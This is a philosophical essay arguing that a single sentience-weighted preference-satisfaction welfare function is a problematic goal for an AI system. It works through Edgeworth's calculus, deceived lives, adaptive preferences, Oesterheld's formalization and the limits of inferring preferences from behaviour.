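# Weighing Preference Satisfaction by Sentience: Problems for a Single Welfare Function as an AI's Goal

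## The proposed welfare function and its parts

A welfare function assigns each possible world a single number for how well the beings in it fare. Economists use such functions to compare policies, usually counting only the members of one society. In AI alignment, the field that tries to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue the right goals, a welfare function can serve as a value target, the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase. One proposal of this kind covers every being that can feel: humans, other animals and, if any ever exist, digital minds, which run on computers.

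To compute it, take each being and score at every moment how well its experience fits its objectives. Multiply the score by a weight that depends on how sentient the being is, then add up the results over the being's life and over all beings. In symbols:

W = Σᵢ ∫ f(sᵢ) mᵢ(t) dt

The index i runs over beings, and the integral runs from the start of being i's life to its end. The match, mᵢ(t), is the score at time t, from −1 for complete frustration of the being's objectives to 1 for complete satisfaction. Sentience, sᵢ, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as a number on a scale where a typical human has 1. The weighting function f turns that number into a weight. With the plainest choice, f(s) = s, the weights are linear, and a being half as sentient as a human gets half a human's weight. Because sᵢ does not vary with t, the weight comes out in front of the integral, and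 each being's contribution is simply its weight times its average match times the length of its life. (That is already a simplification, since a newborn and the adult it grows into get the same s.)

### Where the function comes from

Most of W's structure is utilitarian. Utilitarianism is the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. *Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) divides the classical version into three claims: that our basic moral obligation is to make the world as good as we can, that the world gets better just when the creatures in it become better off, and that creatures become better off just when they get a greater balance of pleasure over pain. The third claim, hedonism, can be replaced without giving up the other two. One alternative is a preference view, on which a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets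 what it wants, whatever that is. W still maximises and still counts only welfare, but it replaces pleasure with something close to preference satisfaction.

The m in W is only close to preference satisfaction as usually understood. It measures the fit between objectives and experience, whereas on the usual view a desire is fulfilled once the desired thing happens, even if the person never hears of it. If a novelist's book finds its readers after her death, she has got what she wanted on the usual view. But it is hard to see how this could have changed her m, and the integral over her life ended before it happened anyway.

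Preference views owe much of their popularity to economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, economists turned to them because pleasure and pain are in people's heads, where they are hard to measure and especially hard to compare between people, while choices can be observed and reveal what somebody prefers. W is also built on preferences, but it still requires interpersonal comparisons. Ranking one person's options needs no common unit between people, but adding one person's match to another's requires a judgement that one of them gains more or less than the other, and W requires the same judgement between a human and a bee.

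The integral has a precedent in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), where the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest value of ∫∫∫ dn dt dp. Here dn stands for a sentient individual, dt for an instant of time and dp for a just perceivable increment of pleasure. The definition required an axiom that pleasure can be measured and that amounts of it can be equated between beings. Edgeworth used the just perceivable increment as his unit and treated all such increments as equal, whoever felt them. He offered this as a practical principle and admitted that it was open to subtle metaphysical objections. W needs a similar axiom that whatever it adds up can be measured and compared between beings.

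### What each symbol leaves open

As long as f(0) = 0, W excludes beings with no sentience. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience, which includes nausea and the sublime as well as ordinary pains and pleasures. Philosophers disagree about whether this capacity is the right test for who counts. David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", creatures that are conscious but feel no pleasure or displeasure, and thinks they still have moral status. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies this, arguing that nobody can explain why consciousness is necessary for moral status without also giving up the claim that it is sufficient. W fits Smithies's view, because it gives zero weight to a Vulcan's preferences, even if the Vulcan has projects and fails at all of them.

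Under the same multiplication, an unconscious AI system contributes nothing, even if it has much of what m measures, which is objectives and success or failure at them. This may settle too quickly whether such a system has moral standing. The Global Priorities Institute agenda notes that if moral standing requires consciousness, it is doubtful that any existing AI system has it, but if a thin sort of desire without consciousness is enough, some existing systems may well have moral standing.

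The term m must mean the same thing for every being in the sum. This assumes invariabilism, the view that one account of well-being fits everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most common position and says it would extend to animals and perhaps to AI. Christine Korsgaard and others hold that humans and other animals need different accounts. If so, a single m adds unlike things. Even with a single account, someone has to say what a hen's objectives are, a problem for which the researcher Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a formal treatment. Someone also has to decide where zero lies on the scale, which determines whether an extra life adds to the total or subtracts from it. The location of zero is uncertain even for humans. Most people place themselves below the midpoint of a standard life-satisfaction ladder, but there is reason to think that the midpoint is well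 above the level at which people stop regarding a life as worth living.

The weight s is the most troublesome part because it can represent two different things. The first is a being's welfare range, the gap between the best and worst welfare it can have at a moment, as a fraction of the human gap. Since m runs from −1 to 1 for every being, a perfectly content shrew and a perfectly content human both score 1, so the weight has to account for any difference in how much they feel. The second is moral status, in the sense of how much a being's interests count, as distinct from how strong they are. Someone who believes that a shrew's pain is as intense as a human's but matters less could choose the same s as someone who believes that it is much fainter but matters just as much at equal intensity.

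Edgeworth had strength of feeling in mind. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) reconstructs the account in his 1877 book. In this reconstruction, a being's pleasure equals its "capacity for pleasure", k, multiplied by a function of its resources that rises at a decreasing rate. The goal is to maximise the sum of these pleasures, so k works as a weight. Edgeworth tied k to a being's place in the "order of evolution", and remarked that under sound utilitarianism, Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, was never intended "to count for one". To maximise the sum, beings of the same order should get equal shares of resources, and where the order differs, beings with more capacity should get more.

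He then applied the argument to people. In his 1879 article, he gave a utilitarian justification for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex, based on "supposed differences of capacity". He advised that until someone could measure pleasure scientifically, the principle that every man and woman counts for one "should be very cautiously applied". He claimed only that one could "roughly discriminate" capacities, and conceded that some applications depended on differences nobody had ascertained.

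Historians disagree about where Edgeworth's utilitarianism went wrong. Peter Newman saw a harmless framework to which Edgeworth later added eugenics, while Baccini thinks the axiom of unequal capacity corrupted it from the beginning. The disagreement may not matter much for W, because nothing in the mathematics determines who gets a low s. Most people would want to block Edgeworth's move by giving every human an s of 1, but that is a stipulation from outside the formula. For other species, the results depend on the quality of the evidence for s, and humans, the species at the top of the scale, supply that evidence.

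The two additions also involve choices. Adding across moments makes their order irrelevant, although some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total that gets worse. It also requires a measure of time, and it is an open question whether an experience should count by its objective duration or by how long it seems to last. Adding across beings means that a large enough gain to some makes up for any loss to others. Edgeworth accepted this in his 1877 book, where he took the aim to be the greatest quantity of happiness, regardless of the number of beings or how it was distributed among them.

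### Why people want such a function

W is attractive partly because it is impartial: no term in it refers to species or to what a mind is made of. A hen, a human and a digital mind with the same s and the same m would count the same. This appeals to people who worry that an AI aligned with human values would inherit human indifference to animals. *Moral alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Ronen Bar with the idea of aligning AI explicitly to be a positive force for all sentient beings, instead of aligning it with human values. *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings*, by the organisation Animal Ethics, makes a related case for today's chatbots. It mostly discusses changes to existing tools such as model constitutions and evaluator guidelines, but it also raises the possibility of redefining the objective function so that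 the interests of all sentient beings get comparable weight. Neither proposal requires W, since one can want an AI to care about hens without having a formula for how much.

The formula also appeals because it yields a number. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain that a social welfare function scores every option, and the best option is by definition the one with the highest score. AI developers already train systems to maximise a utility function, and a welfare function has the same form. The best-known kind, the utilitarian or Benthamite function, adds up everyone's utility with equal weight, whereas W lets f vary the weights. A Rawlsian function considers only the worst-off member of society. Korinek and Balwit are wary of all social welfare functions because they usually leave out considerations other than consequences, such as duties, and presuppose a complete ranking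 of options that a divided society may not have. They also warn that a bad welfare function does harm even when the people who impose it mean well.

A 2026 post on an online AI alignment forum proposed a function closely related to W: the expected value, across possible futures, of pleasure minus pain, integrated over each being's life and over every being with any chance of existing at any time. Its author argues that if you keep asking why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, the answer always ends with some being getting hurt, so feeling is the only candidate for a universal goal. This argument is too hasty, since plenty of people would object to an AI that pleasantly deceived them for the rest of their lives, and Chalmers would object that the function leaves out Vulcans, his hypothetical conscious beings who feel no pleasure or pain.

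The double integral adds up pleasure and pain instead of the satisfied and frustrated objectives that W adds up. It has no separate weight for sentience, so a more sentient being counts for more only if it feels more. A second rule forbids any group from improving its own position at the expense of another being's lifetime total, with an exception for deterring those who break the rule. The author added this rule because a plain sum allows a few to be sacrificed for the benefit of many. The author concedes that the integral still has a gap within a single life, where a long stretch of faint pleasure can outweigh a burst of pain that somebody inflicted. It is less clear how an AI should follow both the integral and the rule, since almost anything worth doing on a large scale leaves somebody a little worse off.

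### One human and 214 hens

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. All of its inputs are inventions for illustration, and nobody should read them as estimates. A human has s = 1, an average match of 0.6 and a life of 80 years. A caged hen has s = 0.3, an average match of −0.5 and a life of 1.5 years. With linear weights:

- human: 1 × 0.6 × 80 = 48
- hen: 0.3 × (−0.5) × 1.5 = −0.225

One hen barely lowers the total. Since 48 ÷ 0.225 is about 213.3, a world with the human and 213 hens still has a positive total, 0.075, and a 214th hen lowers it to −0.15. The hens live short lives and need not all be alive at the same time, so four cages, refilled each time a hen dies, are enough to cancel the human's welfare year by year for as long as he lives.

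The weight affects this result a good deal. If every sentient being counted for one, each hen would contribute −0.75, and 65 hens would be enough. Greater numbers can also offset a lower weight, as Edgeworth saw. In 1877 he wrote that a hundred philosophers would produce more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but that the food that keeps the monkeys happy might not feed twenty philosophers.

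A system that maximises W compares the available worlds with one another, so a total above zero is not enough to permit caging the first 213 hens. Each caged hen lowers the total by 0.225, so caging her is justified under W only if somebody gains at least that much from it. For our human to gain that much, his match would have to rise, for each hen, by 0.15 for the whole eighteen months of her life. An egg at breakfast probably does not raise it that much. If something did, a system maximising W would cage the hen, whereas the second rule of the double integral would forbid caging even one hen if the cage made her life worse than it would otherwise have been.

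The figure of 214 depends on weight being a linear function of s. A nonlinear function that still gave the human a weight of 1 could move the tipping point to 100 hens or to 10,000.

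## What it means for objectives to match experience

Replacing the invented matches of the human and the hen with measured values would require first deciding what a match is. Whether a desire is satisfied could depend on whether the world is as the being wants, or on whether the being believes or feels that it is. When these differ, m has to be based on one of them or require both. They usually agree, which is why the idea of experience matching objectives sounds clear even before that choice is made.

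On what could be called the world reading, a desire scores 1 if the thing wanted is so and −1 if it is not, whatever the being thinks. On the felt reading, it scores 1 if the being believes or feels that it has what it wants, −1 if it believes that it does not, and 0 if it has no idea. The joint reading requires both: 1 if the thing is so and the being knows it, −1 if it is not so and the being knows that, and 0 otherwise. (One could score the mixed cases differently, but zero is the simplest choice.)

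### The machine, the husband and the stranger

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A novelist who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great book. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

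Ordinary deception has the same structure. Suppose a husband wants his wife to love him and wants, just as strongly, not to be deceived about it. She does not love him but hides it perfectly, so he is content.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, quotes a case from Derek Parfit in which a desire is satisfied without any feeling of satisfaction. Parfit meets a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered.

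| Average score over the desires in the case | World reading | Felt reading | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist in the machine | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deceived husband | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same husband once he knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parfit after the stranger's recovery | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once the husband knows the truth, all three readings agree, because his beliefs are accurate. He has lost the love he thought he had, and he is no longer deceived. So a friend who tells him raises his match on the world reading, lowers it on the felt reading and leaves it unchanged on the joint reading. The last result is a little surprising, because the joint reading seems suited to people who care about truth as well as feeling.

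The world reading gives the wrong result in the case of the stranger. Parfit found it implausible that his own life went better because the stranger recovered. Shelly Kagan gives the example of a man who loves prime numbers and hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the world reading implies that his life goes better. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear what this excludes. Heathwood thinks this restriction is a mistake because many of the desires that matter to us are about other things. He would rather count a satisfied desire only when the person is aware that it has been satisfied.

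*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* develops a version of the joint reading, in which satisfying a desire benefits someone at a given time only if she is aware at that time both that she wants the thing and that it is so. Requiring her to be aware of the desire could be demanding. A hen that wants to dust-bathe and knows she is dust-bathing may still not be aware of wanting to, so whether she benefits depends on how little it takes to count as aware.

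W scores how well experience fits objectives, which rules out the world reading, since experience plays no part in it. Whether W penalizes life in the machine depends on which of the other two readings we choose. Life in the machine gets the highest possible score on the felt reading, but on the joint reading the novelist scores 0, which is below our human's 0.6 and well above the caged hen's −0.5.

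### Heathwood on pleasure and desire

Heathwood defends the felt reading and argues that it is the same theory as hedonism. He observes that pleasure is not one uniform sensation, since someone who wants peace and quiet, and gets it, may have no thrilling sensations and still enjoy every minute. So he treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased that something is the case. On his analysis, a person is intrinsically pleased at time t that p if and only if, at t, she desires p for its own sake and believes that p. The belief need not be true. Al Gore, for example, was for a time delighted about winning an election that he had not won.

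Heathwood answers two apparent counterexamples to this by looking at their timing. He craved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal from his childhood, but hated them when he got some. By the time he was tasting the cereal, he no longer wanted to taste it. He also greatly enjoyed a shoulder massage that he hadn't been wanting, because he had no idea it was coming. But as soon as he felt it, he wanted it to go on. When he flossed, he wanted to floss and knew he was doing it, but felt no pleasure. This isn't a counterexample either, because he wanted to floss only for the sake of his teeth.

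Heathwood reduces pleasure to desire, rather than desire to pleasure, because nobody can be pleased that p without believing p, and he thinks two basic attitudes could not have a necessary connection like this. If pleasure consists of a desire plus a belief, the connection is explained. He later defended a similar account of happiness in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*.

If he is right, the felt reading removes the main difference between W and classical utilitarianism, because W still adds up pleasure. Anyone who chose preferences to avoid hedonism would have to choose the joint reading or something close to it.

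To people who dislike what this implies about deceived lives, Heathwood replies that such lives really are high in welfare, and that we judge them harshly because they do badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. This may be a good defence of a theory of welfare, but it doesn't help W much. W has no other scales, so a system that maximises it would have no reason to hold back for the sake of dignity. For those who are not persuaded, Heathwood also describes a fallback in which pleasure taken in something true counts for more than the same pleasure taken in something false. The novelist would then score somewhere between the felt score and the joint score, depending on the size of the bonus for truth, which somebody would have to choose.

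### The argument from sentience

A different argument for the felt reading starts from the question of who can have welfare at all. Willem van der Deijl put it forward in 2020, and Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, summarises it. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Only sentient beings are welfare subjects, that is, beings that can fare well or badly.
2. A theory of what makes lives go well should explain why this is so.
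3. The best explanation is that every difference in welfare comes from a difference in experience.
4. So only experience affects welfare.

"Sentient" here means having any conscious experience at all, which is broader than the capacity for good and bad feelings that s measures.

Some philosophers reject the opening premise. Delon argues in *Agential value* that agency is enough to make something a welfare subject, so some robots and AI systems could have moral status without sentience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that AI agents can have welfare without consciousness, and Veit defends the premise against them in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* Lee also accepts the premise, partly because questions about welfare sound out of place when asked about unconscious things, as when we ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living.

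The link between consciousness and welfare may not need an explanation, either. Lee is inclined to treat it as a starting point for a theory of welfare rather than something to derive from one. Explanations stop somewhere, and if we can ask why only conscious beings can fare well, it seems just as fair to ask why only experiences should make them fare well.

Lee's most useful objection is to the third step and relies on an analogy with weight. Only things in a gravitational field have weight, and their weight depends on their mass, but things outside any such field have mass too. Similarly, a thermostat might have desires in some thin sense, and might even have them satisfied, but only conscious beings benefit from having their desires satisfied. Lee dislikes this theory but sees nothing incoherent in it. If it is coherent, someone can accept that only sentient beings have welfare and still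 hold the world reading.

The joint reading explains the premise too. A thing with no experience can't be aware of getting what it wants, so nothing ever goes well for it on this reading. But two people with identical experiences can still differ in their match on this reading, if one of them is deceived. So even if the argument counts against the world reading, it doesn't seem to favour the felt reading over the joint one.

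Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, asks why sentience should give a being moral status. He challenges the answer that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it by describing Constanze, whose illness keeps her experiential welfare at exactly zero. Her consciousness is worth nothing to her, yet we would clearly wrong her if we could easily cure her and did not.

Another answer is that sentience brings the capacity for welfare, but capacities come in degrees. Counting only an immediate capacity excludes Constanze again, while counting a remote one includes a frozen embryo, even though it isn't conscious. Requiring the capacity to be internal to the being raises a problem in the case of El, who must stay awake during surgery. She could take a drug that blocks all good and bad feeling, or have surgeons temporarily remove the brain centres that produce it. Both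 options would feel exactly the same to her, but only with the removal would she lose the capacity, and with it her moral status.

Van der Deijl's own answer is that a conscious being always has a level of welfare, even if the level is zero. He argues that to have moral status is to have interests that matter morally, that a being has such interests if and only if it has a level of welfare, and that all and only sentient beings have one. This is in tension with his 2020 argument. If being conscious is what gives a being a welfare level, that already explains why only sentient beings can fare well, but it leaves open whether experience alone sets the level.

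The 2025 paper also exposes a gap in W. A radio contributes nothing to the sum, and neither does Constanze while she is ill, though W favours curing her because her match would rise. Van der Deijl compares two acts. One gives good experiences to a conscious being who has so far felt nothing good or bad. The other installs a module that makes an unconscious robot sentient, and equally good experiences follow. He thinks the acts are not morally equivalent, because passing over a subject who already exists would be unfair to it. W gives both acts the same score if the resulting lives have the same weights, lengths and matches.

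### Satisfying a preference or bringing about its object

Even once we settle what "match" means, we still have to say what has value. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, debate two versions of preference utilitarianism. Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which the value lies in someone's preference being satisfied. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the value lies in whatever the preference is for. They link the satisfaction interpretation to a benevolent spectator who wishes everyone well from outside, and the object interpretation to a participant who takes on other people's preferences and sees the appeal of what they want.

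Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, grants that the two versions may agree completely on how well off any given person is. He prefers the object version because it fits what people care about. For example, Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. The meeting attracts her, and she may be quite indifferent to the combined state of affairs in which she wants to meet him and does.

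The gap widens once preferences can differ from what they are now. Suppose we want the rainforests to survive, even in a future where nobody cares about them. According to Rabinowicz, their survival would still be valuable in that future. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that this is no longer a form of utilitarianism, since a world with no preferences could be valuable. Van Roojen (1996) shares this worry but thinks the object version could still count as utilitarian if we say that the things people want make up their good, and that their good changes whenever their wants do.

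W follows the satisfaction interpretation because it counts matches between objectives and experience, so a rainforest that nobody is around to care about adds nothing. This makes W recognisably a theory of welfare, but it also means that W values what a being wants only as part of a match.

### Changing what somebody wants

Changing either the objectives or the experience can improve the match between them. Suppose a young woman wants to become a doctor in a town where no medical school admits women. Her desire scores −1. A school could admit her, which would raise the score to 1, or she could come to want the life of a housewife, which is open to her. All three readings score these two changes equally. Likewise, a farmer could improve the match for caged hens by opening the cages or by breeding hens that don't want to leave.

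Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this pattern well known as "adaptive preferences." The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by desire or happiness. He argued that people who have been poor or dominated for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on desires makes their deprivation look smaller than it is. Martha Nussbaum applied the argument to women who had come to regard abuse or hunger as normal. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that we should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are satisfied.

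Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems morally right to aim to satisfy desires by changing them, so forbidding this entirely would be too simple. Someone who is still hopelessly in love ten years after a divorce is probably better off getting over it than getting the marriage back. But nothing in W distinguishes this case from the would-be doctor's, and that matters more when the maximiser can rewrite desires at will.

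On the object interpretation, talking the young woman out of medicine does not help, because it produces no doctor. But that depends on whose preferences determine the value. In van Roojen's variant, value depends on what people want at the time, so her becoming a doctor stops being valuable once she no longer wants it.

### One trivial wish and ten deep aims

Because m is a degree of fit, it doesn't measure how many objectives a person has or how deep they are. A man whose only wish is for his tea to be hot has a match of 1 when it is. A woman has ten deep aims, among them raising her children well and finishing a history of her town. Seven are fulfilled and three are still open, so her match is 0.7. (If the three had failed and counted −1 each, it would be 0.4.) Both are human and have an s of 1, so the weight doesn't correct this, and W is higher with more people like him in place of people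 like her.

An obvious fix is to let stronger desires count for more. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists would accept this. Say the wish for hot tea has an intensity of 1 and each of the woman's aims has an intensity of 10. If m is still a fraction of the total, he scores 1 out of 1 and she scores 70 out of 100, the same proportions as before. Used this way, intensities change how much each desire counts relative to the same being's other desires, but not how he compares with her.

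That comparison changes only if we stop dividing. In the theory from Heathwood's 2006 paper, each felt satisfaction adds the intensity of the desire to a life's value, and each felt frustration subtracts it. The man now gets 1 and the woman 70. But m no longer has a maximum of 1, and the intensities need a unit that works for every being in the sum. If s already represents how strongly a being can feel, multiplying by s would also count that strength twice.

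Adding up intensities also rewards having more desires. Parfit's example is a harmless drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with an overwhelming desire for another dose each morning, and you have a lifetime's supply. On the summing theory, the addiction improves your life every day, because you satisfy a very strong desire each morning. Parfit took this as a reason to count only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole, and few people would want a life of satisfied addiction. Heathwood is not convinced by the argument.

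According to *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025), theories that identify well-being with life satisfaction give the same verdicts as Parfit's global theory, and may be the same theory. It adds that only accounts of this kind let you decide for yourself what makes your life go well. That is attractive for people, but it is close to fatal for W, which was supposed to include hens, because a hen has, as far as anyone can tell, no view about her life as a whole.

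### Better-informed and untampered desires

Richard Brandt proposed counting the desires people would have if they were fully informed, instead of their actual desires. This is supposed to deal with cases like a thirsty hiker who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water will make him sick. Heathwood thinks such cases don't require this change. The drink is good in itself, because it satisfies a desire, but bad all things considered, because the sickness frustrates many more. A sum over a lifetime, such as W, already includes the sickness.

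Idealising may not work in the cases where it might be needed. A woman who has spent thirty years learning not to want a career could know everything about medicine and still not want to practise it. Heathwood adds that satisfying a desire someone would have only under ideal conditions need not be good for her. The felt and joint readings have a further problem, because she cannot experience the satisfaction of a desire she doesn't have.

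Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*, proposes a different filter, which counts only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to the thing, not mere dispositions to try to get it. This makes the relevant desires harder to measure, because choices alone no longer show which ones count. The filter also would not exclude adaptive preferences, since people who have come to accept a narrow life can be genuinely attracted to it.

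One could instead weight the satisfaction of each desire by a number for how worthy its object is of being desired. Heathwood describes this option too, following Parfit's suggestion that pleasure and worthwhile activities are valuable only together. It would deal with the hot tea if hot tea were given a low number. But W would no longer be neutral about what beings want, and the list of numbers would have to cover what hens want too. Heathwood suspects that many people who appeal to ideal desires already have a list of worthy objects in mind and don't like to admit it.

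The most direct response to adaptive preferences is to exclude desires that result from manipulation. This requires a test that separates manipulation from upbringing, education and therapy, all of which change what people want, often without asking them first. It also requires deciding what to count in place of the excluded desires. The would-be doctor has an earlier desire to go back to. Her daughter, raised from birth to want only a household, has none, and excluding her desires might leave her with no objectives to match. The same is true of hens bred to be content in cages. None of them ever wanted to leave, so the breeder has not changed any hen's mind.

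## Working out what a being's objectives are

The examples of the hens and the would-be doctor included their objectives. A physical description of a hen, however, would list only particles and the forces between them, and would not identify a wish to dust-bathe. Economists avoid this problem by starting with a list of agents and a utility function for each, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A system that maximises W would have no such list, so it would have to work out which physical objects have objectives and what those objectives are.

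### Oesterheld's construction

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to derive the list from the physics. To keep the physics simple, he uses cellular automata, which are toy worlds made of cells, each in one of a few possible states. A fixed rule determines the cells' states at each time step from their states at the step before. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, the cells form a grid and are either on or off. A structure is any pattern on a finite set of cells, and a history, h, is the state of every cell at every step.

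With an unfamiliar organism, Oesterheld suggests, we might put it in different surroundings and see what it tends to bring about. If some quantity goes up wherever the organism is, raising it may be one of the organism's goals. The evidence is weak if the quantity goes up anyway, as entropy does, and a bizarrely specific goal seems unlikely from the start. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, captures all of this:

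P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

Here u is a candidate utility function and str is the structure. The full version also records the time step at which the structure exists. The prior, P(u), is how plausible u is as a goal before anyone looks at the structure, and it could be higher for functions that take fewer symbols to describe. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure. Dividing by P(str) makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

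Oesterheld accepts that a physical world contains only the structure, with no true goal behind it, so it is unclear what P(u | str) is the probability of. He answers by treating "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "someone whose goal was u chose this structure".

The structure's welfare is then the average of what the candidate functions give for the history, weighted by their probabilities:

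U(str) = Σᵤ P(u | str) u(h)

Take a pattern that switches off any nearby cell that comes on, and suppose there are only two candidates. Function A is 1 if most of the world ends up off, and 0 otherwise. Function B is 1 if the pattern's own surroundings stay off, and 0 otherwise. A is simpler, so let its prior be 0.75 and B's 0.25. The pattern can't reach distant cells, which makes it a poor choice for someone who wants A, so let P(str | A) be 0.02 and P(str | B) be 0.18. (All of these numbers are inventions.)

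- A: 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015
- B: 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045

Dividing each by their sum, 0.06, gives A a probability of 0.25 and B a probability of 0.75. The pattern's welfare is 0.25 in a history where the world goes dark everywhere except around it, and 0.75 in one where only its surroundings stay dark, so the second history is better for it.

This ranking depends on the prior, since the first history would have come out better if A had started with a probability above 0.9. It also depends on the scale of each function. Multiplying A by 4 does not change how A ranks the histories, but it raises the pattern's welfare in the first history to 1, which again reverses the result. So the problem of finding a common unit, which usually comes up when comparing individuals, arises even between two guesses about one individual's objectives.

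To get a total for the world, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

Σᵢ Σ_str Σᵤ P(u | str at step i) u(h)

Nobody has to decide which structures are agents, because the sum includes every pattern on every finite set of cells. He expects meaningless patterns to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which have the same value in every history and so don't affect comparisons.

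This may not solve the problem. A hen and the same hen minus one feather are different structures, and presumably both get nearly the same utility function, so the formula would count one hen many times, once for each way of drawing her boundary. Larger animals have more possible boundaries, so they would get more weight, even though nobody chose to weight by size. Equating goals with purposes also causes a problem for farm animals. Someone who wanted cheap eggs might well choose a laying hen, so the formula could count egg production among the hen's objectives.

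The construction also differs from W in what it scores. Since u applies to whole histories, a structure can fare well because of something it never experiences, as on the world reading of a match. The construction has no separate term for sentience.

Oesterheld concedes that the priors are ultimately subjective and that P(str | u) depends on what counts as a rational choice, which decision theorists dispute. He also concedes that nobody could compute the sum, and that applying it to our world would require complete information about every particle. The total can depend on the order of addition and can diverge, though he thinks it may still be possible to compare two histories by adding up the differences between them. He sets aside how to compare utilities between individuals, and he worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result.

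### Why behaviour does not fix preferences

Oesterheld builds an approximately rational chooser into P(str | u), which rules out many other explanations of what a structure does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer would add nothing. They then split the explanation of the policy into a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R gives her policy.

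A being's behaviour alone places no restriction on what it wants, because any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a planner that produces the being's policy regardless of the reward.

The usual way out of such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that at least three absurd pairs do very well:

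- She wants nothing, and her planner just follows her policy.
- Whatever she does has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, and her planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever she does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, and her planner always takes the lowest.

Each of these pairs needs little more than the policy itself plus a few lines of code. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the policy. A pair that we would find sensible needs much more, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is different for wine. This is a conjecture with informal support, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. The most worrying problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a sensible pair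 fits, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what somebody wants from its opposite.

The behaviour of the caged hen with a match of −0.5 would also fit a hen who likes the cage and reliably acts against her own wishes. Her match would then be 0.5, and her contribution to W would change from −0.225 to 0.225. A system that accepted this explanation would try to maximise the number of caged hens.

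Some assumption about how the hen chooses has to rule this out. A common one is noisy rationality, on which the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its value. With two options whose values differ by Δ, the probability of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β measures how reliably the chooser follows her preferences. If a hen chooses litter over bare wire 88% of the time, βΔ is about 2. That could mean β = 1 and a difference of 2, or β = 4 and a difference of 0.5. It could also mean β = −1 and a difference of −2, which is a hen who dislikes litter and tends to choose what she dislikes. Assuming that β is positive settles the direction of her preference, and assuming a particular value settles its strength. Hardly anyone would dispute that β is positive, but the choices themselves do not imply it.

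Treating mistakes as random noise isn't enough for people, who also make systematic ones, so Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann call all such additions normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a mistake. Humans must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody is acting against her own interests, but our judgements also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Looking inside the hen's brain might narrow down the planner, but someone would still need a rule for deciding which brain activity counts as wanting.

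### A thermostat, a chess program and a prime printer

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room gets colder than that. It keeps the room near 20 degrees in all sorts of weather, and few other objects of its size would do so. This makes keeping the room near 20 degrees a strong candidate for its goal under Oesterheld's formula. Checkmate is an even stronger candidate for a chess program's goal, because the program steers towards it from positions it has never encountered.

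A program that computes primes and sends them to a printer is a harder case. Someone who wanted a list of primes might have chosen it, so the formula gives some support to the idea that the program wants such a list. But if we take away the paper, the program carries on exactly as before, doing nothing to overcome the obstacle to producing the list. If we allow the explanation that each thing wants to do whatever it does, then all three machines and even a stone are always perfectly satisfied.

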